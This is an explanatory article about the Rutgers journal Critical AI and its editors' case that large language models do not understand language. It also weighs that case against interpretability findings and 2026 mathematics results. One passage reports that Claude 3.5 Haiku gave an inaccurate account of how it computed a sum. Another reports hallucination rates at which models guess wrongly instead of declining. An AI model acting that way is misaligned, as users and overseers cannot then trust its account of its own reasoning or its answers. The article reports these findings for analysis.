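# The journal Critical AI and its critique of large language models and AI hype

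## The journal Critical AI and its account of the word "intelligence"

*Critical AI* is an academic journal about artificial intelligence (AI) and its place in society. Scholars at Rutgers University in New Jersey edit it, Duke University Press publishes it twice a year, and a Rutgers initiative of the same name runs events and teaching projects. The editor in chief, Lauren M. E. Goodlad, is a professor of English who specializes in Victorian literature. Goodlad and her co-authors have used the journal to argue against large language models (LLMs), the statistical models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Goodlad and her co-authors argue that LLMs do not understand language and that "AI" is largely a marketing term. They also hold that the industry depends on data taken without consent, badly paid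 and mostly invisible labor, large amounts of electricity and water, and the power of a handful of companies.

### The initiative and the journal

The Rutgers group formed in 2018, according to a late 2023 interview with Goodlad from the Rutgers School of Arts and Sciences, *Humanities professor leads interdisciplinary effort*. Its public events began in February 2021 with a lecture by Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had cofounded the AI Now Institute. That autumn the group ran workshops on data curation with the Australian National University. In the announcement, on the Rutgers Center for Cognitive Science's *Critical AI* page, the organizers complained of "the mistaken belief" that text generators like GPT-3 truly understand language. They made this criticism about a year before ChatGPT's release and the boom that followed.

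*Biases in AI*, a reading guide from University College Dublin, dates the journal's first issue to October 2023. Goodlad edited it with Katherine Bode, a digital humanities scholar in Australia, and the two wrote its introductory essay. The issue, "Data Worlds", included a manifesto by the artist Sam Lavigne and an interview with the design theorist Sasha Costanza-Chock. The journal has since reached its fourth volume. The National Endowment for the Humanities funded some of Goodlad's collaborative work until April 2025, when the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency canceled the grant, according to *Lauren Goodlad*, a profile from the University of California Humanities Research Institute.

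The long masthead on Duke University Press' *Critical AI* page includes philosophers, lawyers, artists and computer scientists among the associate editors. Two of them are Emily M. Bender, the computational linguist who co-wrote the 2021 paper that called LLMs "stochastic parrots", and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who works on privacy and fairness. The journal's stated mission is to bring technologists, teachers, legislators and community organizers into research on accountable technology. Board members need not share Goodlad's views, and Bender and Narayanan disagree even about whether "AI" has a usable definition.

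The editors ask contributors to discuss a particular technology in a particular use, because "AI" covers many technologies and has served as a marketing label. Authors may put "AI" in quotation marks to signal the popular sense. The editors refuse work "substantially written" by LLMs or other generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other media from patterns in their training data. For smaller uses, they require a general statement at the start of the article and a citation at each place, as for any outside source.

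That last requirement is a little at odds with the group's advice to teachers. In Critical AI @ Rutgers' *Teaching Critical AI Literacies* (2023), Goodlad and her collaborators ask what it means to cite a chatbot whose own sources are hidden in undocumented training data. The journal's rule therefore works better as disclosure than as citation.

Goodlad and Sharon Stoerger drafted the first version of the teaching document in 2023, and Bender advised on an early draft. Many people have revised it since, and in 2026 Critical AI @ Rutgers was preparing another update. The document combines an explainer with classroom exercises. In one exercise, students describe a fictional AI from a film or novel, explain how its imaginary technology works, and compare it with a chatbot. The group uses "critical AI literacies" to mean knowing how these systems work, what they cost and how to judge claims about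 them. The list for students also covers the difference between a chatbot and a search engine, and the danger of assuming that a conversational program understands or feels. The group tells teachers that none of this requires banning AI or policing students.

The wider field shares the journal's name. In *Critical AI*, their introduction to a special issue of *American Literature*, Raley and Rhee (2023) described a "field in formation" that studies AI as a set of technologies and social practices, and as a concept and an ideology. Under their definition, practitioners need enough technical literacy to navigate code repositories, enough social analysis to connect AI with new forms of capital, and enough history to know where machine learning came from. Rita Raley, who is on the advisory board of the journal *Critical AI*, and Jennifer Rhee want scholars to work close to "the thing itself",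 in a lab, an archive or a classroom. Leonard (2024), in *The 2024 Critical AI Funding Landscape*, adopted their definition for a survey of humanities grants.

### How a language model produces text

Engineers start with a network of simple calculations. Adjustable numbers called weights, billions of them in a large model, determine what the network computes. The engineers also gather a vast amount of text, much of it scraped from the web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the network uses the preceding tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

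In an invented example, the text reads "The hikers filled their bottles at the", and the network assigns a probability of 0.46 to "stream", 0.21 to "spring", 0.12 to "well", 0.08 to "tap" and the remaining 0.13 to everything else. If the actual next word is "spring", the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that word's probability, which is −ln 0.21, or about 1.56. It then works out how each weight affected the penalty and shifts the weights slightly, so that "spring" would now get, say, 0.24 and the penalty would fall to about 1.43. A large model goes through this for trillions of tokens. The weights end up containing whatever regularities lower the penalty, without anyone typing in a rule of grammar or a fact about hiking.

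To produce text, the software runs the same calculation on a user's prompt, picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again. If it picks in proportion to the probabilities above, it will write "stream" a little under half the time. Critical AI @ Rutgers therefore calls LLMs probabilistic, in contrast to systems that return the same output for the same input. This description fits chatbots as most people use them, but the randomness comes from how the software picks each token, and a developer can have it pick the most likely one every time.

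After this training, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with more questions. Companies therefore add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and engineers adjust the LLM's weights to make answers with high predicted ratings more probable. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) counts these ratings among the human work that the label "AI" hides.

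The ratings also complicate Goodlad and her collaborators' statement in the teaching document that generative AI draws on "the most common patterns" in its data. After this stage, the likeliest next word depends on what raters preferred as well as on what was common in the scraped text. In newer models, it also depends on which words led to right answers on mathematics or programming problems that software can check. Companies now also connect LLMs to search engines and other programs. LLMs still calculate the next word, but "predicts the next word" describes little of what the training rewards.

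### A name from a grant proposal

The phrase "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon sought funding for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth College the following year. Bender argues that McCarthy's phrase was marketing from the start. The four needed one name for a varied set of problems, from programming languages to artificial neurons, and wanted some distance from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. They based their proposal on the "conjecture" that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Bender says that calling this a conjecture let them avoid having to support it or define its terms.

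That reading is harsh, because scientists often begin research programs with a conjecture, and calling it one admits that nobody has shown it yet. Edward Feigenbaum, an early AI researcher whom Bender also quotes, called much the same idea a "working hypothesis" in 1963. A narrower version of the objection holds, because the founders chose the name before they had the machines, so the name cannot count as evidence that the machines are intelligent.

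Bender's second complaint is that "AI" lumps together programs with little in common, such as those that predict protein shapes, play Go, match faces, transcribe speech, recommend products or generate text. She argues that the shared name leads the public to imagine a single flexible learner, when "in fact, these are all separate systems". This argument is weaker now that a single LLM-based product can translate, transcribe, describe a photograph and write software, tasks that Bender assigns to separate systems. It holds up better for face matching or systems sold as able to detect criminality from a photograph, because sellers can benefit from the prestige of chatbots even though their products work differently.

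Unlike Narayanan, Bender declines to define AI at all. She reports that Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed three tests in 2024: whether the task takes a person creative effort or training, whether the system's behavior emerged from examples or search instead of a developer's explicit instructions, and whether the system acts with some autonomy and flexibility. She contrasts these tests with Ali Alkhatib's view that AI is an ideological project that moves authority from individuals toward centralized power. The two accounts differ in what a definition is for. Narayanan and Kapoor's tests would help someone decide which products belong together, while Alkhatib's account prompts a person affected by an automated decision to ask who gained control. Raley and Rhee take a more relaxed position and keep the term for reasons of "linguistic pragmatism", though they grant that parts of it are absurd.

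Critical AI @ Rutgers explains that when engineers say a model "learns", they mean that a program adjusts weights to improve predictions. The group thinks decades of such talk have led the public to believe that machines understand and think. The worry is reasonable, although borrowed words do not always mislead; people have talked about computer "memory" for generations without supposing that computers remember as people do. Krašovec (2025), in *The AI effect today*, disputes what he sees as a consensus in the critical literature that systems based on deep learning are not intelligent at all. The "AI effect" is an old name for the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. The history of the label "intelligent" cannot settle whether it fits, so a critic who wants to answer Krašovec needs an account of what intelligence is.

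### Galton, regression and the ranking of people

Goodlad's own history starts before Dartmouth. In the 2023 interview she said that linear regression, "what readers might think of as bell curve thinking", originated with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics" for the project of breeding better humans. Bender calls human intelligence an ill-defined concept with roots in race science and in the idea that a single number can represent a person's abilities. Raley and Rhee list the links between correlation and eugenics among their field's central themes. *The Descent of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces the idea of AI across four centuries to reductive methods in what scholars once called the "sciences of man".

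Goodlad's statement is wrong about linear regression. The method fits a straight line to pairs of measurements (x, y) by choosing the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared errors, Σ(y − a − bx)². The French mathematician Adrien-Marie Legendre published this principle of least squares in 1805, in a work on the orbits of comets, and Carl Friedrich Gauss had worked out the basis of it in 1795, both before Galton was born in 1822. The bell curve, a separate idea that describes how measurements scatter around an average, is also older than Galton.

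Galton did supply the name "regression," which he used for his finding that the children of unusually tall parents tend to be tall, but less so than their parents. He also did early work on correlation, and he used such tools to study heredity in the hope of improving the human stock. In *Putting Humanities in the Loop*, a University of California Press interview from August 2026, Goodlad says that the nineteenth century gave rise to the statistical modeling of human characteristics, including pseudo-sciences that claimed to measure and rank intelligence. This more recent wording fits the record better because it does not trace line-fitting, which came from astronomers, to the study of human characteristics.

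Engineers train an LLM by reducing a total error, so the procedure descends loosely from least squares, a method developed to calculate the orbits of comets. Offert and Dhaliwal (2024), writing from within critical AI studies, fault the field for relying on theories derived from earlier conceptions of computation, and explaining a modern LLM through the history of line fitting runs the same risk. A method's origin also doesn't show whether its results are accurate, since the same arithmetic can be applied to a planet's path or a table of skull measurements.

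Knowing the word's origin can help a critic decide where to look. Galton assumed that people differ in an inherited general ability and can be ranked by it. A company that scores job applicants with a single number may be making a similar assumption, and so may an executive who announces that a machine has passed "human intelligence", as if that were one quantity. In such cases, an investigator can test the historian's suspicion by checking what the score measures and for whom it fails. The next-word penalty used to train an LLM does not rank people. An LLM can still absorb prejudice from its training text, but that criticism concerns the data and does not depend on Galton.

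### Newfield and the right to define intelligence

Christopher Newfield, an associate editor who covers political economy and "numerical culture", wrote an essay for the first issue. The Rutgers English Department describes it as "calling for epistemic equality", a phrase that usually means giving equal standing to the ways of knowing of different people or disciplines. Goodlad made a related complaint in 2023, saying that humanities researchers learn to ask what "intelligent" or "conscious" means, while AI enthusiasts mostly either ignore such questions or answer them from a narrow technical angle. Her complaint has some merit, because an engineer can report how a system scores on a test, but whether the score shows intelligence depends on what intelligence is, which philosophers and psychologists were arguing about long before computers.

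In March 2022 Newfield and Bode led the Rutgers group's discussion of a book that offers one such concept, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. According to the University of Toronto's summary, Smith separates "reckoning", the calculating power that computers have in abundance, from "judgment", dispassionate deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action. He holds that only judgment amounts to full intelligence and that AI is nowhere near it. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, calls this conception of judgment highly idealized. The criticism is strong, because many ordinary human decisions would fail the test too. Equal standing would bring humanists into the argument about what intelligence is, but they would still have to defend their definitions.

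### What the critics accept

Goodlad has said that being "critical" means using the judgment needed to ask relevant questions, and doesn't necessarily mean being negative or even skeptical. In the 2026 interview she also made an exception for "powerful pattern-finding in high-quality datasets" that people curate with experts for a specific task, and gave climate data, radiology and drug development as examples. The teaching document makes much the same exception, but includes community stakeholders along with the experts.

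Raley and Rhee also find some conversational AI acceptable. They admire *Not the Only One*, a talking AI sculpture by the artist Stephanie Dinkins. Dinkins trained it on a small set of oral histories from herself, her aunt and her niece, whereas a commercial developer would have scraped the web. All three family members chose to contribute and kept control of the data.

Goodlad even accepts that chatbots may have a place in some auditing work, and in computer science courses once students have the core skills. The teaching document gives a similar example of an instructor who forbids chatbots for coding in the introductory class but permits them in the advanced one.

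These concessions narrow the argument more than Goodlad tends to acknowledge. By the critics' own standards, a radiology model finds patterns in images but understands nothing about lungs. If they accept it anyway, lack of understanding cannot by itself be their reason to reject an LLM. The objection has to rest on something else, such as how often the system errs, whether its users can tell, or how the company obtained the data and labor. The boundary between the two kinds of model is also hard to maintain in practice, since a developer can take an LLM trained on scraped text and train it further on records that specialists have curated.

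## The argument that language models do not understand or reason

Goodlad and her co-authors treat LLMs' lack of understanding as a basic fact. The most careful argument for this view is in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), which Bender and Alexander Koller, another computational linguist, published in 2020, before the journal existed. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a history of the debate, the paper grew out of a blog post and a long Twitter argument in 2018 and won an award at the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

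### Form, meaning and an octopus

Bender and Koller use "form" for the observable side of language, such as spellings and word order. Communicative intent is what a speaker or writer wants an audience to recognize as their meaning. It usually concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants someone to open. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that someone could use it to convey. To understand e is to work out i. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

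1. Understanding requires a mapping from expressions to something outside language.
2. Training gives a language model only expressions.
3. Nothing could learn the mapping from expressions alone.
4. A language model trained this way therefore does not learn to understand.

The third premise is the hardest to accept, but an imaginary case makes it plausible. On a mirror image of the Earth, people would write exactly the same sentences as we do, including "most people write with their right hand", but by "right" they would mean the side we call left. A program given every sentence from one of these worlds could not determine which world they came from, though a single captioned photograph would give it enough information to do so. The example also suggests that what the program lacks may be small, because it could still learn from the sentences that left and right are opposites and that most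 people favor the same hand.

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by an underwater telegraph cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and listens until it can predict how B tends to reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult, the octopus sends the kind of praise B gave earlier inventions, and A takes it for B's opinion. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give a useful answer.

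Bender and Koller gave a similar message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and its replies were useless. A current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears. It learned from many pages written by people who had met or studied bears, whereas the octopus overheard two castaways. Bender and Koller considered the objection that enough text would solve the problem, but rejected it because people keep talking about new situations. The octopus example has been a poor guide to what LLMs can do, though that alone doesn't show that LLMs understand.

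The second premise also fits newer LLMs less well. In another of the paper's examples, a model reads a huge collection of Java programs, without any of their inputs or outputs, and then has to say what a program does when it runs. Developers also train newer LLMs on problems with checkable answers, which gives them information that the model in the example lacked. Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn some aspects of meaning from datasets that contain more than form alone, such as reading-comprehension questions paired with answers.

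### The stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) turned the argument into a warning in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, describing a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to how those forms tend to combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means involving chance.) Most of the surrounding passage is about readers, who make sense of text by assuming that somebody meant something by it. They do this even when nobody did, so they supply part of the coherence they find in a model's output.

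One of their examples is the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. The police assumed the fluent translation was what he meant.

In a footnote, Bender and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish communicative intent from mere control over a system's style or topic. They ask whether the system or the organization deploying it "has accountability for the truth of the utterances produced". This is a good question for a regulator but a doubtful test of intent, because a company could accept legal liability for its chatbot's statements without changing the software.

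### Signifiers, parole and the desire to say

Goodlad reaches a similar conclusion through literary theory. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure divided the sign into a signifier, the sound or written shape, and a signified, the concept that goes with it. Goodlad says in the University of California Press interview that language models train on signifiers but not on signs. Saussure also separated langue, language as a system of signs, from parole, language as particular people use it. Goodlad's *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language* argues that literary critics in the 1980s treated texts as if they were langue and neglected the act of writing. These critics thought they were following the philosopher Jacques Derrida, but he had turned toward parole.

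Goodlad begins with Winston Smith in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who sits down to start a forbidden diary and forgets what he had intended to say. She calls active users of written language "writing subjects". Winston is losing the power to express himself, which most of Orwell's readers still have. Goodlad's own blank page in Microsoft Word came with a Copilot chatbot she had not asked for. She takes the term *vouloir-dire* from Derrida. It is an ordinary French expression for meaning something, and its literal translation is "to want to say". In her account, people write because they have this "desire to say". She combines this idea with the work of the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who followed the philosopher J. L. Austin in treating language as something people do so that others will recognize what they mean.

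Bender and Koller mostly ask what a listener recovers from a sentence, while Goodlad asks what a writer does to produce one. Her question helps explain why a teacher might reject a chatbot's essay even if every sentence in it is true, since the student has not done the work of finding something to say. It is less useful for deciding whether the software understands anything. Saussure thought that concepts, which he called signifieds, get their value from their contrasts with other concepts in the same language. If he was right, a program that learns in great detail how words contrast may also learn something about signifieds, even though its training data contains only signifiers.

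Goodlad compares LLMs to the "distributional hypothesis" of Zelig Harris, who taught Noam Chomsky. Harris held that words with different meanings tend to occur in different contexts. In an invented collection of text, "tea" occurs 30 times after "a bag of", 40 times after "she drank the" and never after "he shoveled the", which gives it the vector (30, 40, 0). "Coffee" has (40, 30, 0) and "gravel" has (14, 0, 48). A standard measure of similarity multiplies the matching coordinates, adds the results and divides by the product of the two vectors' lengths, which are all 50 here. Tea and coffee score 2,400/2,500, or 0.96, while tea and gravel score about 0.17. The calculation rates tea and coffee as similar without any information about what a drink is.

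In Goodlad's view, LLMs are closer to what Harris described than to langue, which is an idealized picture of one whole language and makes sense only in contrast to parole. Engineers build an LLM from particular texts, usually in many languages, and human workers then help tune it. Her comparison is good, but she concedes more by making it than she acknowledges. Harris thought that distribution carries information about meaning. If LLMs approximate what he described, they have picked up some of that information, and "without any reference to meaning" is too strong.

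### Which evidence could count

In *Stochastic Parrots*, a list of "frequently unasked questions" that she posted in May, Bender (2026) says that the phrase is a description, not an empirical hypothesis. She also accepts that models trained on both images and text meet the 2020 definition of understanding, but only in a very thin way.

If the phrase merely describes how LLMs work, no test score can refute it. But evidence about a model's inner workings could count against it, because "haphazardly" and "without any reference to meaning" are claims about what happens inside the model. Bender's remark about images matters more, because once a system can meet the definition of understanding in a limited way, understanding comes in degrees, and a critic has to say what would count as fuller understanding.

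Margaret Mitchell, another of the 2021 authors, also returned to the phrase in 2026, and said that it does not apply to AI systems, the larger products that companies build around language models. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a critical essay, argues that nobody defined the phrase clearly, so it is refuted under some interpretations and valid under others. People have used it to claim that models lack communicative intent, lack human-like understanding, or cannot reason through hard problems, and evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others.

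Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German literature and digital theory at New York University, objects to this style of argument. In *Language Machines* (2025), he argues that LLMs generate language as a cultural system, and that critics miss this because they are focused on defending something uniquely human. He calls their position "remainder humanism" because it defines humanity by whatever machines cannot yet do, a remainder that shrinks as machines improve.

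### Communicative intent

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to find out how it produces its output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found activity associated with "rabbit" before the model began the second line, which then ended with that word. When they suppressed the activity, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

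A model that chooses the words of a line to fit the rhyme at the end is not stitching words together haphazardly. But the experiment gives no evidence that the model wants a reader to recognize what it means, which is different from preparing a rhyme. Results in mathematics have no bearing on whether a model has this intention, because a proof's validity does not depend on what its author wanted.

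Weatherby's charge is mostly wrong here. Austin and other philosophers connected meaning with speakers' purposes decades before chatbots, so the requirement wasn't invented to exclude machines. The critics can keep their claim, but little follows from it. For example, a traveler can rely on a bus timetable generated by a program that had no desire to say anything.

### Human-like understanding

An older experiment resembles the octopus story. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could then tell from the model's internal activity which squares held which player's pieces. When they changed that activity to match a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. A defender of Bender and Koller can rightly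 answer that the researchers, who knew what a board was, supplied the connection to the real game, but the model had still learned the structure of something its data never showed directly.

Lindsey and colleagues found comparable structure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas before answering. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered "Sacramento". For simple addition, the model used two parallel routes, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it had added the numbers, it described the standard method of carrying the one, which was closer to parroting than to an account of the computation it had actually performed.

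These findings are evidence against the claim that the model produces text "without any reference to meaning", but they do not show that it understands as people do. Weatherby has a point here. Critics who take "human-like" to mean having a body, a childhood and a stake in the conversation can be sure that no current LLM qualifies, but this says very little about what an LLM can do. If they drop "human-like", they have to address Bender's own admission about images and text.

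People who understand a subject also tend to know where their knowledge stops, and the AA-Omniscience test from the firm Artificial Analysis measures something similar. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it failed to answer correctly. In fall 2026 the firm reported rates from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. If two models with these rates each got 60 out of 100 questions right, the one at 59% would answer about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and decline 16, while the one at 4% would answer about two wrongly and decline 38.

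A gap this wide among LLMs suggests that guessing is not simply a consequence of predicting text, since developers can greatly reduce it. Lindsey and colleagues identified part of a mechanism in Haiku. The model declined questions by default, but activity associated with a familiar name switched that default off. Some wrong answers came when the name was familiar but the model had no relevant fact. A low rate doesn't establish understanding, because a model can achieve it by declining often. The high rates still support the critics' practical warning that a fluent answer may be a guess.

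### Reasoning through hard problems

Bender and Koller reported in 2020 that GPT-2 could not reliably finish the phrase "Three plus five equals". Goodlad still puts "reasoning" in quotation marks. In the August 2026 interview, she said reasoning models "slow down the delivery of statistical inference to compare potential outputs", and that she would firmly stand behind nearly every sentence in the journal's 2024 special issue on LLMs.

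By then the evidence was changing quickly. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest level, Tier 4, contains problems at the level of current research. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model, OpenAI reported a Tier 4 score of 98%, rounded from the 97.6% given by 李 (2026) in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. FrontierMath grades final answers, so a skeptic could suspect that a model had guessed some of them or seen them in training. That suspicion is harder to maintain for problems that nobody has solved. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham introduced a newer Epoch test in which a model must prove or disprove 68 statements that were all unresolved as of August 2026.

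The Riemann hypothesis had been open since 1859. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it for beginners. Under the hypothesis, the number of primes up to n differs by roughly √n at most from what one would expect if each whole number x had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he said he had found "working with Claude" (quoted in Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

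The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, and that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement. They then ran the exported proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved, relative to set theory, never to accept a false proof.

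In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LLMs, calls the result amazing but doubts that current AI could have managed it alone. He points to months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician and to the use of Lean and its large library of formal mathematics. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) confirms the guidance, reporting that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting toward one where two ideas might work together. It also reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

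Other results involved less guidance. An August 2026 paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which the Riemann Hypothesis is about, lists Claude (2026) as its author. According to a note in the paper, the model produced and verified the argument, while one person posed the problem and guided the investigation. In October, OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt, according to *Quanta Magazine* reporting cited in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

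Marcus is right that Lean matters. If a system got each line right with a probability of 0.99999, and errors were independent, the chance of 17 million correct lines in a row would be 0.99999^17,000,000, or about 10⁻⁷⁴. With a checker, the system can retry each line that fails. But Lean can only confirm that a step is valid, and most valid steps don't help prove the theorem. Somebody or something has to choose the ones that do, and Claude did a good part of that. If we follow Mitchell and say that the whole system did the reasoning while the language model inside it remains a parrot, we can infer almost nothing from the word "parrot" about what a product built on an LLM can do.

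The claim that LLMs cannot reason through hard problems is therefore false, at least in mathematics. Marcus's better point is that few other fields have anything like Lean, so success in mathematics may not carry over to medicine or business. Performance is uneven even among technical subjects. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index.

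Some mathematicians and philosophers now ask whether people can understand a machine's work, rather than whether the machine understands it. The Association for Human Mathematics objects in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human being can claim to understand the document or take responsibility for it. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and learn from. Weatherby might call this another retreat to the remainder, since a machine has met the formal standard and the critics now ask for something more. But mathematicians made much the same complaint after two colleagues used a computer to prove the four-color theorem, about coloring maps, in 1976. According to Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026),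 Alpöge has since said that his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a "joke" and that it is closer to 60,000. Aaronson, who used "stochastic parrots" in his title ironically, expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

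## The critique of hype, from chatbot design to company claims

In April and October 2024, *Critical AI* published a two-part special issue on LLMs and chatbots, edited by Goodlad and Matthew Stone, a computer scientist who works on language processing. Some contributors wrote about particular products. *Harriet Tubman's Deep Voice*, by Wallace and Peeler, begins with a genealogy website whose software makes the dead relatives in old photographs blink and smile. Goodlad and Stone object more broadly that companies have taken a statistical tool with modest origins and sold it as a mind. They could be right even if LLMs can reason, because a company can exaggerate what a working product does.

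### From ranking sentences to writing them

Stone, Goodlad and Natalie Sammons wrote a history of chatbots for the special issue. According to the summary by Critical AI @ Rutgers, they argue that engineers developed the architecture behind GPT models as "probabilistic scorers" to improve transcription and translation.

Speech recognition shows what a scorer does. The software receives a signal s, the recorded sound, and looks for the words w that are most probable given that sound. By Bayes' rule, P(w | s) = P(s | w) × P(w) / P(s). The last term is the same for every candidate, so the software can ignore it and choose

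argmax P(s | w) × P(w),

the words that make this product largest. The first factor measures how well the words account for the sound. The second is the language model, which measures how likely anyone is to produce those words at all.

Suppose a recording fits "she wanted I scream" slightly better than "she wanted ice cream", with P(s | w) of 0.5 against 0.4. The language model gives the first string a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the second 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the two probabilities for each string gives 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 4 × 10⁻⁸, so "ice cream" scores 800 times higher.

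In translation, the foreign sentence takes the place of the recording. IBM researchers pioneered this approach, and Mitchell's *Whether Something Works* describes a mock "medieval disputation" between its supporters and the defenders of linguistic rules at a 1992 conference. Engineers could estimate P(s | w) only from already translated sentences, which were often scarce. They could train the language model, P(w), on any text in the target language, so it was the part they could expand.

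A chatbot writing freely has no recording or foreign sentence to check its text against. It has only P(w), the probability of a sequence of words, and uses it to generate new text instead of ranking candidates. Bender makes a similar distinction in a Carnegie Council conversation, where she calls language models very useful for transcription, translation and spellcheckers.

The history is more complicated than this. Claude Shannon was already generating strings of words from statistics in 1948, and the 2017 transformer, the design underlying today's LLMs, translated sentences directly instead of scoring another program's candidate translations. Users can also restore a signal. Someone who pastes in a contract and asks for a summary can check the summary against the contract, and a programmer can run the code the system writes. The argument is strongest when a user asks for facts and the system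 has only its weights to draw on.

### A program that calls itself "I"

Older commercial chatbots handled a short list of requests, such as checking a balance or changing a booking. Bender (2024) points out in *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* that they were brittle and slow to extend, but that users could tell fairly easily what they were for. A chatbot that replies to anything doesn't show users what it is for.

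The best-known early chatbot, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966), was much simpler. It imitated a psychotherapist using what *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as rule-based word substitutions. It picked out a keyword, swapped "my" for "your", and fitted the result into a stock phrase. When it found nothing to use, it could fall back on a line like "Can you think of a specific example?", which suits almost any complaint. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) reports that a colleague nevertheless asked Weizenbaum to leave the room so she could keep talking to it in private. Douglas Hofstadter later wrote of the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to credit a conversational program with understanding or feeling.

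Weizenbaum may not have meant ELIZA to be a chatbot. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) presents the program as a platform for studying conversation and quotes his description of it, "in the coldest possible light", as a "translating processor". If so, people mistook a language tool for a listener more than half a century before ChatGPT.

Critical AI @ Rutgers argues that OpenAI abandoned decades of best practice by releasing a chatbot that calls itself "I", and that companies now design products to "invite, trigger, and monetize" the effect. The group cites OpenAI's flirtatious "Sky" voice from May 2024, a checkout feature that let people shop inside ChatGPT, and Meta's plan to use conversations with its chatbot to personalize ads.

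The commercial part of this claim is well supported, but the history needs qualifying. Hobbyists and researchers had been entering an annual Turing Test competition since 1991 with programs that posed as people. The new development was a large company using the same pose for a product people consult for information.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) accepts that the ELIZA effect "has its place", but argues more specifically that the plain meaning of ChatGPT's output can mislead people about how it works and what it can do. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) adds that a single confident answer with hidden reasoning creates an illusion of authority, and calls for designs that give users more control.

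The group also points to lawsuits over suicides and to OpenAI's estimate that more than a million people a week express suicidal intent to ChatGPT. The estimate shows how many vulnerable people the design reaches, but it doesn't measure harm, since people can tell a chatbot about despair it did nothing to cause. This criticism doesn't depend on the argument about meaning, because a company could remove the "I" without retraining the model from scratch. It becomes more pressing as models become more capable, because the first-person pose becomes more convincing.

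### Version numbers and easy answers

Goodlad and Stone called both their introduction and the special issue "Beyond Chatbot-K", where the K can stand for whichever number comes next. In the University of California Press interview, Goodlad explains that companies "mythologize version numbers" to make progress look unstoppable. She and Stone expected GPT-5 soon after the issue appeared, and she calls GPT-5's eventual launch one of OpenAI's least impressive.

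For *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) examined company websites, statements by prominent technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles published between late 2022 and August 2024. ChatGPT's early page invited people to "Ask me anything!" although the system could not then look anything up. Journalists also contributed to the hype. By Bareis' account, the *Times* used the metaphor of a battle between companies more than the chief executives did, and Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. Goodlad's emphasis on what companies want people to believe leaves out the role of journalists.

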